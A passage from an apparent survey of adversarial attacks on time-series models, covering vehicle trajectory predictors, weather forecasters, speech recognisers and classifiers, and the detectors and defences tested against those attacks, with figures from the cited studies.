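A perturbation can satisfy the shared-timestamp constraint and still describe behavior that is impossible for the real system. Ruling this out requires a model of the system, not just statistics of the signal. Road vehicles are the simplest case because a few equations describe their motion well.

A self-driving car uses a trajectory predictor, a neural network that takes the recent positions of a nearby vehicle as input and forecasts its path over the next few seconds. In the attacks below, an adversary drives the nearby vehicle along a slightly altered path so that the predictor forecasts, for example, a lane change that doesn't happen. All the experiments used recorded or simulated traffic.

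### Small shifts, impossible accelerations

Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s and a sensor records 12 positions, a tenth of a second apart. Adding a sawtooth of ±0.1 m changes the lag-1 autocorrelation of the positions only from 0.750 to 0.756. Acceleration, however, depends on the differences between consecutive steps, divided by the square of the time between samples. The sawtooth changes it by

$$\frac{4\times0.1\ \text{m}}{(0.1\ \text{s})^2}=40\ \text{m/s}^2$$

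or about four times the acceleration of gravity. With only two samples per second, the same sawtooth would need 1.6 m/s², which any car can manage.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, perturbed positions with PGD while keeping speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration each within three standard deviations of its mean in the test data. They moved no position by more than 1 m, which keeps a car driving in the middle of its lane inside that lane.

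If a perturbation breaks a limit, the attack multiplies the whole perturbation by the largest factor between 0 and 1 that brings it within every limit. This shrinks a jagged perturbation but doesn't smooth it.

Across ten combinations of predictors and datasets, the attack raised the average error of the predicted positions by 167%. On Apolloscape, a set of urban recordings, the error rose by 239% with the 1 m limit and by 86% with a limit of 0.2 m. When the attack had to mislead every prediction over three seconds, the increase on Apolloscape dropped from 239% to 142%, because overlapping histories had to share one perturbation.

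### Perturbing the controls

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, objected that limits taken from a dataset are too loose. The highest acceleration in nuScenes, another urban dataset, is over 20 m/s², while a top sports car reaches only about 10. Their attack perturbs the driver's controls instead of the positions and uses a motion model to work out the resulting path. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, write such a model in a form equivalent to

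$$v_{t+1}-v_t=\tau a_t,\qquad h_{t+1}-h_t=\tau\kappa_t v_t$$

$$x_{t+1}-x_t=\tau v_{t+1}\cos h_{t+1},\qquad y_{t+1}-y_t=\tau v_{t+1}\sin h_{t+1}$$

Here $\tau$ is the time between samples, $v$ the speed, $h$ the heading, and $x$ and $y$ the position. The controls are the acceleration $a$ and the curvature $\kappa$, which is 1 divided by the turning radius and depends on the steering.

The attack first runs these equations backwards to recover the controls, acceleration and curvature, from the recorded path. It changes the controls within fixed limits, runs the equations forwards to get a new path, and gives that path to the predictor. It then backpropagates the prediction error through the predictor and the motion equations to each control, changes the controls again, and repeats the process. Every path is drivable if the motion model and its limits are right.

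Two positions per second are too few to recover the controls accurately, so Cao and colleagues first reconstruct a denser path that passes through the recorded points and obeys the limits.

The table compares AdvDO with Zhang and colleagues' older attack across 150 nuScenes scenes, giving the average error of the predicted positions in metres. The older attack was run both with its original limits and with limits based on real vehicles.

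| Predictor | No attack | Position attack, dataset limits | Position attack, vehicle limits | AdvDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer, with map | 1.83 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer, without map | 2.20 | 2.66 | 2.20 | 3.81 |
| Trajectron++, with map | 1.88 | 2.53 | 1.93 | 3.20 |
| Trajectron++, without map | 2.10 | 2.76 | 2.17 | 3.58 |

When the position attack used the dataset limits, 9% to 14% of its paths curved more sharply than a real vehicle can. With vehicle limits, it had almost no effect, and a tester who tried only that attack would have judged the predictors robust. AdvDO raised the error by 70% to 85% without breaking the curvature limit. The position attack's weak result therefore came from its search method, probably because one violation anywhere in a path shrinks the whole perturbation.

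The predictors depend heavily on the vehicle's latest state. A version of AdvDO that left this state unchanged raised the error by only 15% to 32%.

Realistic examples also made better training data. Training on AdvDO's paths improved robustness by 54%, while training on the position attack's paths was much less effective. Cao and colleagues suggest that this is because those paths are unrealistic.

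### What drivability costs the attacker

Schumann and colleagues measured how much of an attack's effect depends on impossible motion. They attacked Trajectron++ on 1,024 left turns from a driving simulator, with 12 past positions per turn, a tenth of a second apart. Their own attack could change each acceleration by up to 2 m/s² and each curvature by up to 0.05 per metre. Every attack had to keep the past path within 0.9 m of the original.

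| Attack | Average prediction error (m) | Largest shift of past path (m) | Average acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 | – | 0.5 |
| Positions | 4.045 | 0.77 | 53.4 |
| Positions, dataset limits | 3.073 | 0.71 | 49.4 |
| Controls | 1.030 | 0.84 | 1.7 |
| Controls, future path limited too | 0.250 | 0.15 | 0.9 |

The first three attacks moved the path by similar distances, so a bound on distance can't distinguish them. But the position attacks required average accelerations of about 5 *g* and turns with a radius of 5 cm or less. The dataset limits hardly helped, partly because the recordings include collisions with extreme accelerations. Perturbing the controls still made the error nine times as large as on clean data, but the increase was only about a quarter of that from the unrestricted position attack.

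The last row concerns a different problem. Most studies compare the altered prediction with the path the vehicle originally took, but that path may no longer be possible after the change. If the altered approach makes a left turn impossible, a predictor that expects the car to go straight on is right. Schumann and colleagues therefore perturb the future controls as well and keep the whole path close to the original manoeuvre. This cut the error to about twice its clean level. Part of the reduction must come from the smaller shift, 0.15 m instead of 0.84 m.

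They also tested an attack that hides a coming collision. The attack moved the past path by no more than 7 cm on average, and the prediction stayed close to the original turn, but in 72% of cases the altered future path hit the self-driving car. Because the input changed so little, this result probably has more to do with how little a past path can reveal about a driver's next 1.2 seconds than with the predictor's weakness.

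The motion model smooths the path but not the controls. If the attacker alternately adds and subtracts 2 m/s² over the simulator's 12-step window, the car ends up 12 cm ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Adding 2 m/s² throughout would move it 1.32 m ahead. A slowly varying perturbation moves the car much further within the same limit, so attacks of this kind tend to produce smooth paths.

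Schumann and colleagues' limits don't link one acceleration to the next, so they allow a swing from −2 to +2 m/s² in a tenth of a second, which is far more abrupt than normal driving. Zhang and colleagues did limit the rate of change of acceleration. For vehicles, the autocorrelation of the accelerations and curvatures would therefore be more informative than that of the positions, but none of these studies reports either autocorrelation.

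### Drivable attacks in 2026

In *DTP-Attack*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that explicit motion limits are unnecessary. Their black-box attack starts from a path that already misleads the predictor and moves it step by step towards the original while keeping it misleading. They expect closeness to the original to keep the path realistic, and they check vehicle dynamics only when counting successes. The attack caused false manoeuvre predictions in 41% to 81% of cases, with the lowest rate for a predictor that also uses a map.

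The low sampling rate may explain why closeness seemed sufficient. Both datasets had two positions per second. At that rate, a perturbation that alternates between +0.3 m and −0.3 m requires an acceleration of 4.8 m/s², comparable to hard braking. At the simulator's ten positions per second, the same perturbation would require 120 m/s².

Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, ran adversarial attacks on recordings from German roundabouts, keeping the altered paths drivable. Shifts of at most 0.25 m raised the error of Trajectron++, the more accurate of two predictors on clean data, from 0.12 m to 4.99 m, but raised the error of the other, ADAPT, only from 0.54 m to 0.66 m.

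Their defence averages the predictions for 20 noisy copies of the past path. Adding the noise to the controls makes impossible turns less likely in the copies. For Trajectron++, the defence worked best when they added noise this way and also trained the predictor on such copies. This reduced the error under attack to 0.49 m but tripled the error on clean data to 0.38 m.

Limits on a vehicle's motion don't cover the rules of the road. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), the paths predicted under attack were often smooth and physically possible but left the lane or overshot the exit of a turn. These paths were the predictor's outputs, but an altered input could have the same problem.

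### Hiding in the uncertainty of weather data

Weather has no control input like a vehicle's steering, and attacks on weather models have so far used statistical limits. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a Google model that predicts the next state of the global atmosphere from two consecutive states 12 hours apart. GenCast forecasts further ahead by using its own predictions as inputs.

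Each state is an estimate. In a process called data assimilation, weather services combine observations with a short-range forecast to get values on a regular grid. The difference between that forecast and the final estimate is the background error. Imgrund and colleagues use it as a measure of natural uncertainty and keep their perturbation well below it. For each variable $v$, they require

$$\mathrm{mean}(\delta_v)=0,\qquad \mathrm{sd}(\delta_v)\le\epsilon_v$$

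over all grid points. They cap the added noise at 0.25% of the background error's standard deviation. They chose this value to stay below the influence of a single satellite, since about 100 contribute data.

The tests covered 100 populated places and changed the input two days before the target time. On average, about a third of the permitted noise was enough to produce a false forecast of extreme wind or heat, and a false forecast of extreme rain took less. With all of the permitted noise, predicted temperatures rose by an average of 24.6 °C and predicted 12-hour rainfall by 221 mm. The attack could also remove a real event from the forecast, such as the rain of Cyclone Amphan in 2020. But when it hid the European heat wave of 2006, the forecast showed 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea in summer, which a forecaster would probably question.

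These limits hide the perturbation in measurement noise, and a statistical test for extra variance rarely detected it. The limits don't constrain autocorrelation, because they restrict only the mean and standard deviation, which permits any spatial pattern. One grid point out of 65,160 could change by 255 times $\epsilon_v$ if the others hardly changed. Natural errors are probably similar at neighbouring points because those points share satellite passes and the same short-range forecast, so a perturbation with a realistic amount of noise could still have an unrealistic spatial pattern.

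No rule connects the perturbations of the two states either. Temporal autocorrelation can't detect a mismatch between them, because two different values always have a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.5. Measuring the effect over time would require a longer series of attacked states, and the shared-timestamp constraint would apply to that series because each state appears in two consecutive inputs. Imgrund and colleagues attack one forecast at a time and leave sustained attacks to future work.

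The autocorrelation of each variable may still hardly change, because the perturbation is tiny compared with the weather's variation. The attack also alters the gridded state directly. A real attacker could alter only the observations, which assimilation would then blend with other data.

### A patch and its edge

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) limited which parts of the input the perturbation could change. They attacked the weather model FourCastNet. In their tests, the model started from a single atmospheric state with 20 variables, so the input had no temporal autocorrelation to preserve. One attack changed only the temperature 2 m above the ground. Another changed that temperature only within a 200 × 300-cell rectangle over South America.

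A smoothness term penalises the total variation of each map, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring cells. It resembles the jump penalty that Pialla and colleagues used for time series, but it applies to the whole altered map rather than just the perturbation, and only when the map is rougher than average. The rectangle was clearly visible in the plots without the penalty, and the change was more diffuse with it.

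Deng and colleagues object that perturbing a patch can create a break between the patch and its surroundings, which alters the data's autocorrelation. They make the same objection to the GenCast attack, but that attack perturbs the whole globe, and only its target is limited to a region.

The objection does apply to the rectangle, because Arif and colleagues set the perturbation to zero outside it after every step without requiring the values just inside to fade towards zero. The resulting edge would barely change an average over the whole map, since only about one in 2,000 pairs of neighbouring cells lies across it. A check for such edges has to compare the differences across the border with those elsewhere.

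Arif and colleagues describe both perturbations as smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates. The norm of the patch perturbation was 0.105 times that of the noise, and the norm of the global temperature perturbation was 0.565 times. But the noise covered all 20 variables everywhere, while each attack changed only some of those values. The typical change to the affected values, on the scale of the model's inputs, was 0.59 for the patch attack and 0.76 for the temperature attack, or about 2 and 2.5 times the 0.3 for the noise.

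The patch attack also failed to produce the temperature pattern the attackers wanted, though it did change the forecast over South America. Arif and colleagues suspect that the model dilutes local changes by mixing in information from neighbouring regions.

### Winds that do not match the pressure

Arif and colleagues consider it a success that the attack changed temperature but not wind or surface pressure, which are correlated with temperature. Leaving those variables unchanged makes the attack harder to notice for someone who looks at one variable at a time, but it can break the physical relations between variables.

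Wind and pressure are the clearest example. Away from the equator and above the air that friction slows near the ground, large-scale winds blow roughly along lines of equal pressure. Their speed depends on how quickly the pressure changes across those lines. For the northward wind $u_N$,

$$u_N\approx\frac{1}{\rho f}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial x}$$

where $p$ is the pressure, $x$ the distance eastward, $\rho$ the density of the air, and $f$ a factor that reflects the Earth's rotation and depends on latitude.

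If an attacker adds 2 m/s to the northward wind everywhere on a regional map, at every time step, the wind's temporal autocorrelation and Moran's *I* stay the same. But at 45° north, the new wind would require the pressure to rise by roughly an extra 2.5 hPa over each 1,000 km eastward. If the pressure map doesn't change, it no longer matches the wind map. $R_T$ and $R_S$, the scores that Deng and colleagues used to evaluate FABLE, can't detect this mismatch because they treat each variable separately.

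Wind depends on differences in pressure, so jagged perturbations matter here as they do in vehicle paths. On a one-degree grid at 45° north, a pressure perturbation that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 hPa from cell to cell corresponds to wind changes of about 2 m/s. The autocorrelation of the pressure would barely change, since pressure normally varies by many hPa.

A consistency test could compare the wind on a map with the wind that the pressure implies, before and after an attack. The two also differ in real weather, especially near the equator and in fast-changing storms, so the test would need to compare any mismatch with the usual size of those differences.

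The outputs of a weather model can look consistent even when nothing enforces consistency in the inputs. When Imgrund and colleagues tested GenCast on Hurricane Katrina, they targeted only the predicted wind speeds, but the storm's centre of low pressure moved as well, because GenCast had learned the relationship between the two from real weather.

AdvDO changes a cause of a car's motion and uses a physical model to compute the consequences. None of these weather attacks does this. The closest equivalent would be to perturb the observations and run the full assimilation. The assimilation's short-range forecast would probably restore some of the balance between variables, but it might also weaken the attack.

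## Tests by detectors, filters and human judges

Temporal plausibility helps an attacker only if it makes the attack harder to notice. Keeping the autocorrelation close to the original, hiding the change from a person and evading a detector are separate goals, and an attack often meets some but not all of them. Converting a temperature record from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the autocorrelation unchanged at every lag, but any reader would notice the change. A sawtooth of ±0.1 is barely visible in a plot of the slow autoregressive series, yet a residual test on 100 values almost always detects it.

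### Comparing part of a recording with the whole

*Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) presented an early detector based on temporal structure, for use in speech recognition. It transcribed the first half of a recording and compared the result with the matching part of the full transcript. For ordinary speech the two nearly agree. The full transcript of one clean recording began "then good bye said the rats", and the first half alone gave the same words except "raps" for "rats". When an attack made the system output "this is an adversarial example", the first half alone gave "thes on adequate". The attacker had tuned the perturbation to work on the whole recording, and it failed on the first half alone.

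Yang and colleagues measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random attacked recording looks more inconsistent than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. When the detector transcribed the first half of each recording, it reached 0.936 on one speech collection and 0.930 on another. When it transcribed the first four fifths, it reached as high as 0.969.

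Yang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the check. Perturbing only the first part of the recording worked 2% of the time, and attacking the two parts separately and joining them failed. For a third attack, they trained the perturbation on both the whole recording and its first half. This lowered the AUC to 0.607 when the detector also cut the recording at the halfway point, but the AUC was still 0.889 when the detector cut at a random point. They concluded that random cuts made the method robust, but in their own tests the AUC with random cuts fell to 0.785 when the attacker prepared for three cuts instead of one.

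*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examined a series of published defences, noted that the attacks in these experiments sometimes failed even though they had no limit on size. An attacker who may add any amount of noise should always succeed eventually, so the fault probably lay in the attack. The revised attack accounted for cuts at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the recording at once. For each partial recording, the target was as much of the target phrase as would fit the length of the current partial transcript. This attack fooled both the recogniser and the randomised detector every time. The median perturbation needed was 46 units on a 16-bit scale of 65,536, compared with 41 without the detector.

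The check compares only transcripts, so an attack can pass it without preserving the waveform's autocorrelation. If the perturbation grew from 41 to 46 and kept the same shape, its energy would rise by 26%. By the mixing formula, the shift in autocorrelation would grow by about as much, so an attack that evaded this detector would preserve the autocorrelation slightly less well.

A more recent audio detector also has "temporal" in its name, but the word refers to the course of training rather than time within a recording. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) tests an input on copies of the model saved during training, here 70 copies of a speech recogniser. The detector caught 95.7% of successful attacks by SMACK, which changes the rhythm and intonation of speech, while rejecting 1% of clean recordings. SMACK predates the detector, so the result doesn't show how the detector would do against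 an attacker who knew about it.

### Entropy, fluctuations and recurrence plots

In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks In Time-Series Data*, Abdu-Aguye, Makihara and colleagues (2020) looked for signs of disorder in the inputs to time-series classifiers. They measured each series with sample entropy and detrended fluctuation analysis, which Kim and colleagues later used to test their trend-adaptive attack. A one-class support vector machine, trained on clean series alone, then used these measures to flag outliers, so it needed no examples of attacks. Its best detection accuracy against FGSM and BIM was 97%.

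Sample entropy shows why such a detector can notice small changes. It counts the pairs of short stretches in a series that match to within a tolerance, usually 0.2 standard deviations, and then counts how many pairs still match after adding one more value to each. If $B$ pairs match at first and $A$ still match afterwards, the entropy is

$$SE = -\log\frac{A}{B}$$

In a series with standard deviation 1, a perturbation of ±0.1 can change the difference between two values by up to 0.2, the full tolerance. Such a perturbation can therefore eliminate many matches while barely changing the lag-1 autocorrelation.

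The 97% was a best case. On 13 of 85 datasets, the method produced no usable features, perhaps in part because the entropy is undefined when no pair still matches. Kim and colleagues trained their version on attacked series as well as clean ones, but its results still varied widely. For FGSM attacks on convolutional networks, it classified 100% of cases correctly on olive oil spectra but only 56% on ECG200, a heartbeat dataset where guessing gives 50%. It reached 96% on ECGFiveDays, another heartbeat dataset, so a detection rate from one dataset may not hold on another, even for the same kind of signal and the same attack.

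A second detector turns the series into an image. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar (2023), in *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers*, used the recurrence plot, a square grid that compares every value with every other:

$$R_{t,u} = |x_t - x_u|$$

They made two more versions of the image with standard operations that remove small bright specks or fill small dark ones. These operations change an image with fine speckle more than a smooth one. After adjusting all three images for local brightness and contrast, they summarised each image's values with two numbers, which gave six features per series for a one-class support vector machine.

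The recurrence plot contains the autocorrelation, along with much other information, such as the position of each event. For a stationary series, the average of $R_{t,u}^2$ over all pairs $l$ steps apart is approximately $2\sigma^2(1-\rho(l))$. Adding a sawtooth of ±0.1 to the series leaves the difference between two values unchanged if they are an even number of steps apart and shifts it by 0.2 if they are an odd number apart. This produces a fine checkerboard, the sort of texture that the speckle operations respond to. A slow perturbation changes neighbouring cells by almost the same amount and leaves little texture, so the detector would probably miss it. It would also miss a series played backwards, provided its filters are symmetric, because reversal only rotates the image by half a turn.

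The method ranked above the 2020 detector on the 85 datasets, against FGSM, BIM, PGD and a version of BIM with momentum. It produced usable features on every dataset and was 3.65 times as fast on average, though slower on the longest series. But Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar report ranks instead of average detection rates, and they tested the method only against attackers who did not know about the detector.

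False alarms may matter more than either comparison. Both detectors used a setting that treats about a tenth of the clean training series as outliers. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, a detector that flagged a tenth of clean inputs would raise about 100 false alarms for each attack it caught, even if it missed none.

Detectors can also learn their own features. One kind uses an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct a series, then flags the series if the reconstruction is poor. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* that a simple autoencoder can catch more than 95% of ordinary attacks on some tasks. On UWave, a dataset of hand gestures, they found that a perturbation needed a norm below 0.08 to escape detection. In a series of 300 values with variance 1, a perturbation with that norm has a mean square of about 0.002% of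 the variance, far too little to affect the autocorrelation noticeably.

Ding and colleagues evaded the autoencoder by changing only a few time steps. For a fixed norm, changing one value in 50 allows each change to be about seven times as large as it could be if every value changed. On UWave, changing fewer steps cut the detection rate for attacks on an LSTM network from 90.9% to 6.8%. The attack's success rate rose from 19.3% to 27.3%, so most attempts still failed.

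*ReLATE+* (2025) combines detecting an attack with choosing a classifier that can withstand it. False alarms would then do less harm, because the system could switch models instead of discarding the input.

### Three anomaly detectors on weather maps

The most direct test of whether preserved autocorrelation hides an attack comes from Deng and colleagues, who ran three anomaly detectors on attacked ERA5 temperature maps. Each detector used statistics computed from the wavelet components of the input at several scales:

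- The PCA detector finds the main directions in which the features vary and flags inputs that don't fit them.
- The isolation forest splits the data at random and flags inputs that only a few splits are enough to separate from the rest.
- The local outlier factor flags inputs in sparser regions than their nearest neighbours.

The table gives each detector's recall, the share of attacked inputs it flagged, with the F1 score in brackets. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged inputs that had been attacked. The $R_T$ column repeats the change in temporal autocorrelation.

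| Attack | $R_T$ | PCA | Isolation forest | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABLE | 0.029 | 7% (0.12) | 95% (0.77) | 53% (0.58) |
| STPGD | 0.060 | 14% (0.25) | 94% (0.77) | 62% (0.65) |
| ALA | 0.074 | 9% (0.16) | 97% (0.78) | 58% (0.62) |
| TAAOWPF | 0.079 | 12% (0.21) | 98% (0.79) | 60% (0.63) |
| FGSM | 0.175 | 36% (0.51) | 100% (0.80) | 94% (0.84) |
| Random noise | 0.225 | 100% (0.98) | 100% (0.80) | 100% (0.87) |

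Deng and colleagues conclude that FABLE is the hardest attack to detect, but the margin is small. Although FABLE's changes were less than half the size of ALA's, the detectors' recall was only 2 to 5 percentage points lower for FABLE. STPGD disturbed the autocorrelation less than ALA, but two of the three detectors flagged it more often. Among the four iterative attacks, $R_T$ therefore predicts detection poorly. The two crude attacks stand out on both $R_T$ and recall, but they made by far the largest changes.

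The isolation forest's high recall came with many false alarms. Its precision against FABLE was 0.65, so for every attacked input in the test it flagged about

$$0.95\times\frac{1-0.65}{0.65}\approx 0.51$$

clean ones. The other rows give nearly the same figure, as they should if the clean inputs are the same throughout. With equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs, the forest would have flagged half of all clean weather. With twice as many clean inputs as attacked ones, it would have flagged a quarter. The same calculation gives about 0.3 false alarms per attacked input for the local outlier factor and 0.03 for PCA.

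This problem is hard to see from F1 scores, because flagging every input in a balanced test gives an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than the local outlier factor scored against any of the four iterative attacks. In the balanced test, the forest flagged 95% of FABLE's inputs and roughly half of the clean ones. It therefore separates attacks from clean data to some extent, but a weather service could not discard half of its genuine data.

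None of the three is a test of autocorrelation at particular lags, although the wavelet features may contain some of the same information. For example, the average squared Haar difference coefficient at the finest scale is $\sigma^2(1-\rho(1))$. But a detector that pools statistics from many scales could miss a small shift at one of them. These results therefore don't show how well FABLE would do against a test on the increments or residuals, which react much more strongly to a sawtooth.

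### A variance test under ideal conditions

Imgrund and colleagues gave the defender as many advantages as they could and still found that their attack on GenCast would usually escape. They assumed that natural errors in the weather data are Gaussian, with a constant variance that the defender knows exactly. The attack adds its own noise, so the total variance becomes

$$\sigma_b^2+\epsilon^2$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the natural error and $\epsilon$ that of the perturbation. A chi-squared test then checks whether the variance is higher than it should be. For each attack, Imgrund and colleagues used the smallest perturbation that produced a false forecast of extreme weather. AdvDM and DP-Attacker are older attacks on other kinds of diffusion model.

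| Attack | Wind | Temperature | Rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| Attack on GenCast | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

The attack is hard to detect from the variance. Because variances add, noise with 1% of the natural standard deviation raises the variance by only 0.01%. This is smaller than the chance variation in the estimated variance, which would be about 0.06% for a global weather state with more than five million values, even if their errors were all independent. Real errors are correlated, which makes the estimate even less reliable.

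The test also can't be run as described, because it needs the errors separated from the weather, and nobody knows the true state of the atmosphere. In that respect, even the low detection rates overstate what a defender could detect in practice.

A variance test ignores order. Shuffling the errors among grid points or between the two time steps wouldn't change the result, so the test can't detect an unnatural pattern in space or time. In the example with 1% noise, a defender who knew the exact pattern of the perturbation could look for that pattern alone, and the signal would be about 22 times the chance variation, compared with 0.16 times for the variance test. A real defender wouldn't know the pattern, but the model's weights are public, and they determine which patterns change the forecast most.

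Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence, and their experiment supports this for tests of total variance. Weather services already check whether observations are consistent in space and time. Imgrund and colleagues argue that these checks are too coarse to catch the attack because they are designed for ordinary errors. That is plausible for perturbations this small, but they didn't test the attack against such checks.

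### Smoothing the input or adding noise

A defender can also try to destroy the perturbation without detecting it. Li and colleagues trained five classifiers with an extra layer in front that either smoothed the input with a Gaussian filter or added white noise to it. The table shows the success rate of their attack with the Fourier penalty, which favours high frequencies. The figures in brackets are the average distance between clean and altered series in successful attacks.

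| Network | No defence | Added noise | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime | 0.738 (0.740) | 0.667 (1.019) | 0.698 (0.615) |
| LSTM-FCN | 0.729 (0.645) | 0.645 (1.084) | 0.717 (0.514) |
| MACNN | 0.594 (0.489) | 0.564 (0.967) | 0.486 (0.612) |
| ResNet18 | 0.908 (0.323) | 0.763 (0.922) | 0.810 (0.601) |
| TS2V | 0.653 (0.855) | 0.542 (1.307) | 0.524 (1.117) |

Adding noise and smoothing both helped, but about half or more of the attacks still succeeded on nearly every network. With noise, the attacker had to make changes 38% to 185% larger. With smoothing, the changes had to be larger on only three of the five networks. On the other two, the average change was smaller, possibly because the attacks that needed the largest changes now failed and were left out of the average. Adding noise also made three of the classifiers less accurate on clean data, while TS2V became more accurate.

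Smoothing mainly reduces fast changes. A Gaussian filter with a width of one time step shrinks a sawtooth to 1.4% of its size but leaves a wave with an 80-step period at 99.7%.

Added noise instead makes fast components unreliable. White noise has equal power at all frequencies, so it obscures a smooth signal most at high frequencies, where the signal has little power. In the autoregressive series with coefficient 0.95, the power of noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is 39% of the signal's at the highest frequency and 0.03% at the lowest. Training on such data should therefore lead a classifier to rely on the slower components.

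Li and colleagues explain both defences in terms of autocorrelation, arguing that they disturb local correlations and leave long-range ones almost intact. But by the mixing formula, white noise shrinks the autocorrelation at every nonzero lag by the same factor, 0.99 in the example, so the frequency explanation fits better.

Evidence that smoothing particularly hurts high-frequency attacks is thin. Li and colleagues point to TS2V, where smoothing pushed the success rate of the Fourier-penalty attack (0.524) below that of the same attack without the penalty (0.525). The penalized attack still needed much smaller changes, with an average distance of 1.117 instead of 1.883.

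In experiments on speech, Yang and colleagues tried several simple filters, most of which removed much of the effect of ordinary attacks. When the attacker took the filter into account, attacks on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, succeeded 92% of the time against halving the sampling rate and 98% of the time against either median smoothing or rounding to coarse steps. These attacks were louder, with the perturbation's peak rising from 1.6% of the recording's level to 6.6% with median smoothing, 8.5% with the lower sampling rate and 28% with rounding. Yang and colleagues cite roughly 0.6% to 18% as tolerable to human ears, so only the attack against rounding exceeded that range. A defence may still be useful if attackers can get past it only by making the attack easy to hear.

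The obvious way for an attacker to adapt to a smoothing filter is to use slower perturbations, which can also escape a residual test. A system that smooths its data before running the residual test will remove the sawtooth that the test could have found.

### What a clinician can see

Human judgement matters most in medicine, where a doctor may look at the same recording that is given to the model. Han and colleagues built ECG perturbations from Gaussian kernels and described them as invisible to human experts. This supports the view that smooth perturbations can escape a reader's notice, but it does not measure the autocorrelation.

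The way an ECG is displayed can hide a perturbation from a clinician. Standard ECG paper moves at 25 mm per second and shows 1 millivolt as 10 mm. At 300 samples per second, each millimetre holds 12 samples. A sawtooth of ±0.02 millivolts would make the line look about 0.4 mm thicker than usual, which a clinician might attribute to the printer. A program that compared neighbouring samples would detect that the difference between them changes sign at every step. A clinician could also see the sawtooth clearly by zooming in on a screen.

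A clinician can also see a change without finding it suspicious. For example, a slow wave added to an ECG could look like the normal baseline drift that often occurs as the patient breathes or moves.

Studies with human judges need to separate two tasks. In the first, judges say whether the original and altered recordings show the same heart rhythm, which tests whether the attack preserved the correct diagnosis. If it did, the model's new answer is an error. In the second, judges pick out the altered recording, which tests whether the attack is visible. An expert could spot the altered recording and still give both the same diagnosis.

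The second task needs many trials. A reader who guesses on 100 pairs will usually get between 40 and 60 right, so a score of 55 could come from luck or a slight ability to see the change. Showing pairs also makes the change easier to spot than in a clinic, where the doctor has only one recording and no reason to suspect it.
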